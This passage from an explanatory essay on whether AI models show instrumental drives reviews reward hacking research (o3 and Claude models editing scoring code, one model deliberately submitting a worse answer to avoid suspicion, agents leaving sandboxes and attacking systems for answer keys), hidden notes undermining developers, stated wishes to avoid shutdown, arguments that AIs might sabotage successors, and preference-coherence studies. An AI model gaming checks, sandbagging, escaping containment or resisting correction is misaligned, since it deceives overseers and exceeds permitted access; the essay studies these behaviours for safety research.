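Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models in a series of environments that offered increasing opportunities for gaming, starting with ones that rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that computed their reward, which no earlier environment had taught them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rewrote this code in fewer than 1% of runs. Retraining the models not to game their environments did not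 eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

The experiment showed that minor gaming can spread to more serious behavior, but its series of environments was artificial. Uuk and colleagues think the main uncertainty is whether models would tamper with their reward in ordinary conditions.

Models that had not gone through Denison's series soon began to interfere with their scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 altered scoring code or found answers that the scoring program had already computed. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and it did so in every run of one of those tasks. The research tasks let the model see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier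 and may have prompted it.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. Clearer instructions didn't reduce cheating on one task, where o3 originally planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. Telling it not to cheat left the rate unchanged, and asking it to use only methods the designer probably intended gave a rate of 95%, although with so few runs the increase could be chance. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring higher, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

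The behaviour continued in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one programming test. Developers also described cases in their system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and behaviour. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was supposed to speed up a training program but moved the work to a part that the timer did not cover. Another time, it obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Mowshowitz notes that six later record-setting entries on a public benchmark used the result that OpenAI's long-running model had left its sandbox to publish.

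If these cases reflect a drive that grows with ability, stronger models should cheat more often. Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the evidence mixed. One comparison found that stronger models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third found that stronger models cheated less. The exceptions suggest that differences in training matter a lot. The trend toward more sophisticated cheating is clearer.

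Models also keep trying other ways to cheat when someone blocks the first, which is hard to explain as a single memorised trick. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a very strong program, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. They accept the finding for o3, but object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when some may just have been bad moves.

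### Does it happen when it won't raise the score?

A model with a memorised trick should use it wherever the usual cues appear, even when the trick does no good, whereas a model that removes obstacles should leave a limit alone when it isn't in the way. But a single useless attempt to cheat doesn't distinguish the two. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. That could have been a habit, but a model that wrongly believed the answers were there would have done the same.

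Researchers therefore need to control what the model believes about its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader used in training rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete a coding task by breaking that promise.

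The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by about 68 in the late one.

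In both cases, using the tool helped finish the task, and someone with authority wanted it finished. A model that simply removed obstacles to its task should therefore have broken the promise about equally often in each. The late version seems to have been trying to satisfy the grader, an aim that Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This aim is narrower than a general drive to remove limits, but it was not confined to this test. The same sensitivity to the grader appeared when the model could falsify a report, and even in harmless choices such as which quotation marks to use in code.

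The experiment covers one training run of a model from 2025, and the invented documents may have changed the model in other ways. But its result fits the earlier shortcut experiment, in which agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help. In Anthropic's tests of the newer Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is further evidence that such representations can affect what a model does.

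### Does it carry over to new settings?

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating. When the models chose between two styles of code, the grader's supposed preference shifted the choices of the original gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more sensitive to a grader's preferences in general, but the size of the effect varies between models.

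Bad behaviour can spread for reasons other than usefulness. Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model began to sabotage research and fake good behaviour when it learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, and cheating was just as useful, but the other bad behaviour disappeared. The experiments with insecure code showed the same pattern.

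The broadest test is another Anthropic experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew it could game. In simulations, including one based on the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus left its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

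Yet Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving could not earn it a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. Its methods had carried over to new settings, but it still seemed to use them only to raise its score. Qi and colleagues caution that ordinary alignment tests barely detected the model's problems, so its apparent good behaviour elsewhere is weaker evidence than it would be for a model whose problems those tests could reliably detect.

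### Does it persist after the obstacle is gone?

None of these experiments directly tested what a model does with its access once the obstacle is gone. Denison and colleagues found that reward tampering persisted after retraining, but a habit can also persist, so this finding doesn't show that the model has a drive.

Researchers could test this by giving an agent a three-hour job, a two-hour limit and the ability to change its settings. If the agent extended the limit, they would remove all time limits, tell the agent they had done so and guarantee it full marks for finishing. The agent might keep editing the old setting out of habit, though this would have no effect. An agent that had extended the limit only to raise its score should finish the job and leave the settings alone. If it instead secured permanent control over the settings, or over the limits on other jobs, it would be acquiring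 control it no longer needed for its task. Researchers could help to rule out habit by also offering control that could never be used, like the useless second server in the invoice example.

### Would seizing the reward end acquisition?

Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model might eventually try to take control of the reward process. Suppose it succeeds and can give itself the highest possible reward. If it cares only about its present episode and nobody can revoke the reward, it has nothing more to gain, so it would have no reason to keep acquiring resources such as servers.

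If the model cares about later rewards, it has to protect its control. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 each day until its developers intervene, which they do with probability p after each day. If a reward tomorrow is worth γ times as much as one today, the expected value of its position is

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Reducing the daily risk of intervention from 1% to 0.1% raises this value only from about 9.2 to 9.9 when γ is 0.9, but from about 91 to 500 when γ is 0.999. A short-sighted model would therefore give up little to defend its reward, while a far-sighted one could have good reason to acquire money, copies of itself or influence over its developers. Acquisition would continue even though the reward was already at its maximum.

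A model might also pursue high scores only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. If it controlled its reward, it would no longer have to satisfy the grader, but that wouldn't achieve the other goal. Whether it went on to acquire more would depend on that goal.

Hacker-Opus showed no sign of caring about reward beyond its episode, so on this account it would have little reason to keep acquiring resources once it had secured a perfect score. But if an episode lasted for weeks and gave rewards throughout, even a model that cared about nothing after the episode ended could benefit from gathering resources to protect its control of the reward.

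## Do models try to improve themselves?

An agent could also gain by becoming more capable, and Omohundro expected almost any advanced system to attempt this. People now use "self-improvement" to mean three things: developers using AI to build better AI, researchers building systems whose assigned task is to rewrite themselves, and a model raising its own abilities when nobody asked it to. Only the third, spontaneous self-improvement, would support Omohundro's prediction. The other two still matter because they show how much a model could do if it tried.

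### Developers using AI to build AI

Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. On 29 November 2026, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term means AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve later AI systems.

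The statements are compatible because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without dramatically changing the overall pace. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Writing code is also only part of the work. If AI makes a share f of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times faster. For example, if coding is 30% of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.37 times faster.

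The effect seems to be larger at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysing the benchmarks, and outsiders can't check much of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

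Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

None of these companies has a system that does the whole job alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its successor autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested one part of that job by asking agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the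 human technique's gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments.

People assigned the task in all of this work, so none of it meets the requirement that the behaviour be unrequested. But an agent that writes training code for its successor has an opportunity to try to make that successor more capable or to hold it back.

### Systems told to rewrite themselves

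In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more literal kind of self-improvement, the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite increased expected utility. It resembles Omohundro's chess robot, but requires a proof to guard against mistakes. The Gödel machine remained theoretical because useful proofs of that kind are extremely hard to find.

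Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Their system starts with one programming agent, made of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. The language model never changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and selects some of them as parents in each round. It uses each parent's record of successes and failures on programming problems to choose a possible improvement, such as a better way to edit files. The parent then writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, and the resulting agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

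Choosing only the best agent each time could lead to a dead end, so the selection also favours agents that have few descendants. An agent's weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(a − a₀))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its score, n is the number of working agents already made from it, and λ and a₀ set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. With a midpoint of 50% and a steepness of 10, an agent that scores 50% and has four descendants has a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one.

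After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen on two programming tests, from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The agents had given themselves finer control over reading and editing files, and had learned to try several solutions and compare them. The gains were smaller when a fixed agent made the changes, which suggests that earlier improvements helped the agents make later ones.

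The researchers chose the goal and built the loop that prompted each parent to change itself. No agent could edit the process that selected parents. Some later systems relax this last restriction. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit their own procedure for making changes, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In these systems, the developers still decide what counts as an improvement.

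One episode resembles the score tampering described earlier. Agents sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used, so Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these false claims. In some runs, an agent edited its own code to remove the markers that the checking program relied on, which raised its score without solving the problem. Self-edits are therefore not always improvements, even in a system designed for self-improvement.

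The experiment also weakens one version of the claim that models lack the necessary ability. A language model from 2024 could more than double an agent's score by improving the software around it, without access to the model's weights. Current agents often have permission to edit this kind of software.

### Has a model done it unasked?

No well-documented case shows a model trying to improve its own general abilities without being asked. The closest cases involve agents that leave something for later runs or change their own working conditions.

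In one of their tasks, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues let agents leave hidden notes for future sessions. Agents took only 13 shortcuts across that task and three others, so they left such notes in at most 13 of that task's 240 runs, or about 5%. A note also might not make a later session more capable.

Apollo Research found hidden notes in a more worrying setting in 2025. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo's tests put strong pressure on an early version of the model to pursue a goal, and the model left notes for future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The notes were meant to carry the goal forward, which is closer to Bostrom's goal-content integrity than to cognitive enhancement.

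Agents designed to maintain their own memory can change in ways that nobody requested. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) found that accumulating memories could weaken a model's safety training. One customer-service agent began to offer refunds too readily because its records linked refunds with good ratings. It had become better at getting good ratings, but its developers had built it to learn from its records, and nothing suggests that it was trying to become more capable.

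The major incidents include no known case of a model trying to improve itself either. The AI Scientist gave itself more time but no new abilities, and ROME's mining did not make it more capable. OpenAI's research systems would have been a natural place for the July agents to try to improve themselves, but the published accounts describe them pursuing answers, credentials and ways to fool a scorer.

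Developers mostly test for behaviours related to self-improvement, not for self-improvement itself. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes assessments of loss of control and of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Self-improvement could appear in any of these assessments, but a test designed to catch cheating may give an agent no reason or opportunity to upgrade itself. The lack of evidence would be more informative if researchers had often looked for self-improvement directly.

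Researchers would also have to distinguish a drive to self-improve from ordinary good work. An agent with 40,000 invoices may write a small program to read them faster. Nobody asked for the program, and it makes the agent more capable, but it helps with the assigned job. If the agent finished the invoices and then spent three hours building tools for jobs it hadn't received, that would be harder to explain as part of the task.

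### What models say they want

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used one language model to write large sets of questions and another to filter them, then counted how often the models they tested gave the answer that matched a particular trait. One set concerned a desire for recursive self-improvement. In the study overall, larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and more training on human feedback increased the stated desire to avoid shutdown. This was early evidence for the view that the drives would grow with ability.

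Later tests gave models more room to answer. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) gave models written scenarios and found cases in which a model told to make money turned to copying itself. In interviews that Anthropic held before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, the model expressed concern about its lack of lasting memory and asked for some form of continuity. Memory would make it more capable in some respects, so this is arguably a wish for improvement. But the interviewers had asked about its preferences, and asking for memory is very different from secretly giving itself memory.

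A model's stated wish to improve itself is weak evidence that it would try to. The model may be playing a character, and stories about AI contain many machines that want to be smarter. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own views, so a model may just be giving the answer the user seems to want. A model can also say it wants to improve without doing anything about it.

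A model's denial that it wants to improve itself is weak evidence. A model trained to follow OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec*, which ruled out goals of this kind, could deny having them regardless of how it would act. Tests are more convincing when a preference affects something other than the model's answer about it. In the coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues describe, the model's preference for a task distorted its prediction of how the coin would land. Researchers could adapt this test by having the coin decide whether a model receives an upgrade.

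### Why a capable AI might fear its successor

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the usual view that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", because being smarter helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) uses the standard case for AI risk to argue against this view. If people should fear a more capable AI because they can't be sure it will share their goals, then an AI should fear a more capable AI for the same reason.

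Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and is considering building a better AI. If the two have different goals, they will compete for resources. They may still compete if the successor copies the original's goal. If that goal is to maximise the paperclips that *it* makes, each AI will want to maximise its own output.

The original AI could instead have both systems trained on the same objective, or it could retrain itself. Salib thinks the danger would remain, because training doesn't always instil the goal it rewards. The first AI might have earned its rewards by bending metal and come to value bending metal for its own sake. Its successor might find that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI also couldn't easily copy its real goal across, because that goal would be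 spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

Salib in effect argues that two items on Bostrom's list can conflict. Cognitive enhancement helps an agent achieve its goals, but it endangers goal-content integrity if it might change those goals.

### Which ability comes first?

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders.

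| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the danger, then stops to solve alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can improve itself safely |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can improve itself safely |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can |
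| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. An AI that deliberately improves itself must understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, which is nearly all it needs to recognize the risk. It must also be good at machine learning research, so self-improvement is harder than recognizing the risk. Alignment should be harder still, since few capable systems would also be aligned. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, but few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

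He adds that the alarming orders would be less alarming if they proved likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, because they can already improve AI.

Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He seems to have been right about which abilities would appear first. He reported that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear another but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research. However, the plateau he predicted has not appeared at Anthropic, where AI has helped speed up progress.

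Salib could answer that people are still in charge and that AI systems can't yet improve themselves alone. Owen and Bye's results support the second point. But Salib also suggested that a capable AI might hinder its developers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, and models now write most of the code at some labs. If they feared replacement as he describes, one might expect a few clumsy attempts at sabotage by now. Models that neither push for their own improvement nor resist their successors fit his account about as badly as they fit Omohundro's, and look more like assistants doing the work they were given.

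### Could AIs hold back together?

Even if every AI preferred not to improve itself, each might improve itself anyway for fear that another would get ahead. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than people can. They might show each other their code to prove that they intend to hold back, or predict what exact copies of themselves will do. Also, only a few systems might be able to improve themselves, and a small group is easier to coordinate.

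He acknowledges that people might keep building new systems and break the agreement, so he considers whether AIs might also obstruct human research. They would have another reason to do so, because developers usually stop running old models when better ones arrive.

Selection works against such an agreement. If 99 systems hold back and one improves itself because it doesn't care whether its goals survive, that one may soon be strong enough to ignore the rest. Reading another system's code would also offer little protection if its real goals were hidden in its weights, and Salib concedes that this may be a hard problem.

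### Safe upgrades and shared goals

The most practical reply to Salib is that some upgrades hardly threaten an agent's goals, such as faster processors or an algorithm that provably gives the same answers in less time. Salib accepts that better hardware would be fairly low-risk. But he argues that obtaining it might require many conspicuous actions, perhaps even building a chip factory, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. However, an agent can rent a faster server without building a factory. The Darwin Gödel Machine also achieved large gains with its language model frozen, so an agent could improve only its tools and avoid most of the danger that Salib associates with training.

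Whether a riskier upgrade is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent already is to achieve its goal. Suppose it has a 50% chance now and would have a 90% chance after an upgrade, but an upgrade that changed its goal would be worth nothing to it. It should accept if the chance of keeping its goal is above about 56%, which is 50 divided by 90. An agent that already has a 95% chance, and could reach 99%, needs to be about 96% sure of keeping its goal. Many agents today can already complete their tasks, so they would have little reason to take the risk.

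Small steps don't remove the problem if the risk accumulates. Suppose the agent needs 50 minor upgrades to raise its chance of success from 50% to 90%, and each has a 1% chance of changing its goal. It would keep its goal through all of them about 61% of the time, so its overall chance of success would be 54%, slightly better than the 50% it has without upgrading. If each upgrade has a 2% chance of changing the goal, the overall chance falls to 33%. The agent also couldn't count on undoing a mistake. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered that a version with changed goals would want to keep them, so it would not choose to go back.

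Another reply is that an AI could copy its goal exactly. Millions of identical copies would have the same values, and none would need retraining. Salib objects that copies with a self-centred goal would compete with each other, and that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways their members didn't intend. The competition objection fails if the goal is about the world rather than the agent. For example, an AI that wants more paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, has no reason to compete with a copy that wants the same.

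Salib allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its priorities. But he expects AIs normally to have self-centred goals, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. Being rewarded this way doesn't determine what a language model learns to care about. An agent rewarded for producing a correct spreadsheet could learn to care about producing it, about the spreadsheet being correct, or about neither once the job is over. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for agents that care about their own achievements and would have to retrain themselves to improve. An agent that has a goal in the world and can improve itself by editing its tools has much less reason to avoid doing so.

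### An observation that would count

Researchers could look for a drive to self-improve by giving an agent a series of jobs and a folder containing its own instructions and tools. They would permit the agent to edit the folder but not suggest that it do so. The agent would have some spare time on each job and could finish it with the existing tools. In half of the runs, they would tell the agent that its edits would carry over to later jobs, and in the other half, that the software would erase them when the job ended.

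An agent that rewrites its tools equally often whether or not the edits will last is probably following a programmer's habit. If it spends spare time on this only when the edits will last, and independent tests confirm that it has become more capable and not just better at earning a high score, it is improving itself because doing so is useful later. Finding the same pattern in invoice, translation and scheduling tasks, with models from several developers, would be good evidence of spontaneous self-improvement.

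In a further version, the researchers could offer the agent both better tools and retraining that might change its values. An agent that took the tools but refused the retraining would behave as Salib's argument implies, while one that took both would be closer to Omohundro's robot. The researchers could then tell the agent that a different model would do all the later jobs. If it kept improving the tools, its aim would seem to be more to get the work done than to increase its own abilities.

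## Do models' preferences become more coherent as they grow more capable?

Omohundro also predicted that self-improving systems would remove the inconsistencies in their preferences and come to maximize expected utility. The other predictions partly depend on this one, because the formal arguments that agents will acquire resources mostly assume that those agents maximize expected utility.

### The money pump

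Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a $1 fee, then B for C, and finally A for B, each time for the same fee. The agent accepts every trade because it prefers what it is getting. It now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Omohundro's version, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter standard. The agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which offers were coming, which excludes losses that come only from ignorance.

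Removing the cycle from an agent's preferences isn't enough to give it a utility function. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles and certain outcomes fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if those preferences meet four conditions.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
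- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another, with worse odds, is worse than Y.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses such results to argue that an agent without consistent utilities will sometimes throw away things it wants. Arbital calls this following a dominated strategy, one where another strategy would have been better in some respect and worse in none. If very capable agents don't waste what they value, they should look like maximizers of expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls this argument surprisingly simple, since it would let people learn something about advanced AI before anyone knows how to build it.

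*AI prediction case study 5* points out that the risk of being exploited doesn't by itself make a system reform its preferences. Real agents can only approximate perfect rationality, because calculating the expected utility of everything takes too much work.

### Can an agent avoid losses without a utility function?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited by Yudkowsky and others establishes what they need. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Of the theorems that do, some concern only an agent's beliefs, and another assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive a utility function from the avoidance of losses but overlooked completeness and continuity.

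Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness condition. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap. No utility function can describe this gap, because the egg and the album would need the same number and the egg with a dollar would need a higher one, so the agent would have to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album.

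An agent with such a gap could still lose a dollar by trading the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

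Defenders can challenge that proviso. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody assumes that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that respects this principle will violate transitivity, which makes a money pump possible again. Thornley's agent would then need a different defence or have to reject the principle.

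The policy also requires memory. A language model that starts each conversation afresh doesn't know what it turned down in earlier ones, so it can't follow the policy across conversations unless it keeps notes. An agent that keeps notes will gradually behave as if it had filled in the gaps in its preferences. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will treat the album as better than the egg. It could come to behave like a maximizer in the areas where it has made many choices.

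### Any behaviour maximizes something

A different objection is that describing an agent as maximizing expected utility rules out no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, with the point that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. An agent that opened and closed the same invoice forever would perfectly maximize a utility function that assigned 1 to doing exactly that and 0 to everything else.

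Whether an agent has been money-pumped depends on what it cares about. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly away and come home. The passenger isn't worried, because they wanted the trip. An agent that pays 3 to go from A to C to B and back to A might likewise enjoy the journey.

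Grace nevertheless thinks coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that already cares about results in the world, but pursues them inconsistently, would get more of what it wants by correcting the inconsistency. This argument assumes the agent already has such goals, so it doesn't show that a language model will acquire them.

Because of this objection, researchers testing for coherence have to decide in advance what counts as an outcome, and then check whether a single ranking of those outcomes predicts choices they didn't use to build it.

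### Asking models to rank 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times. Because 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

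They then fitted a utility to each outcome. A model's answers vary, so they treated the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues chose the means and variances that best matched the answers, and used them to predict the model's answers about other pairs.

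The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and preference cycles were rarer. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

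This is strong evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, as Omohundro would predict. But he expected systems to repair their own preferences to avoid losses, whereas training made these larger models more consistent, without any repair on their part. They may be more consistent simply because they know more about which events people consider good. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings were also more alike, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause.

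The content of the rankings gives only mixed support for the other predicted drives. Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, but this preference didn't grow with scale, and models disliked coercive power more as they got larger. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

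### Do better options win more often?

The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick "A" regardless of which event it was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference this way when they have to choose one option. Averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better, which supports this interpretation. Translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them or changing the labels had little effect on GPT-4o's overall ranking.

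But averaging treats a preferential gap as indifference, since both can produce an even split. To tell them apart, researchers have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes, as in the example of adding a dollar to the egg.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a related test on 100 of Mazeika's outcomes. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write six variants of each outcome, three less attractive than the original and three more attractive. Models then chose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never pick a better version less often than a worse one when the alternative is the same. If the versions are ranked from worst to best, a model that picks the fourth 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time fails the test.

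On average, models passed only 59.5% of these comparisons. Yet when they had to choose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently recognize an improvement, but improving an outcome sometimes made them less likely to choose it over something else.

The test is strict because one small dip in six steps fails the whole comparison. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right about 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of comparisons. But the test is also lenient, since a model passes if the improvements don't change its choices at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices changed little as the options improved. The scores are therefore better evidence that models are not perfectly coherent than of how far they fall short.

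Greater size did not reliably help. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The base version of GLM-4.5, before any post-training, scored only 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues had to read the base model's preferences from its probabilities, which may make small dips easier to detect. Still, the gap suggests that much of the consistency comes from post-training. If so, the same training that seems to restrain the other drives may make models more coherent.

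Tests using economic choices also find imperfect coherence. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce models' average numerical judgments. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), used six measures of how well models' choices conform to the axioms of utility theory. All the models they tested were averse to risk, but to very different degrees, so models that agree about which outcomes are good may still choose different gambles.

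### Choices that models have to carry out

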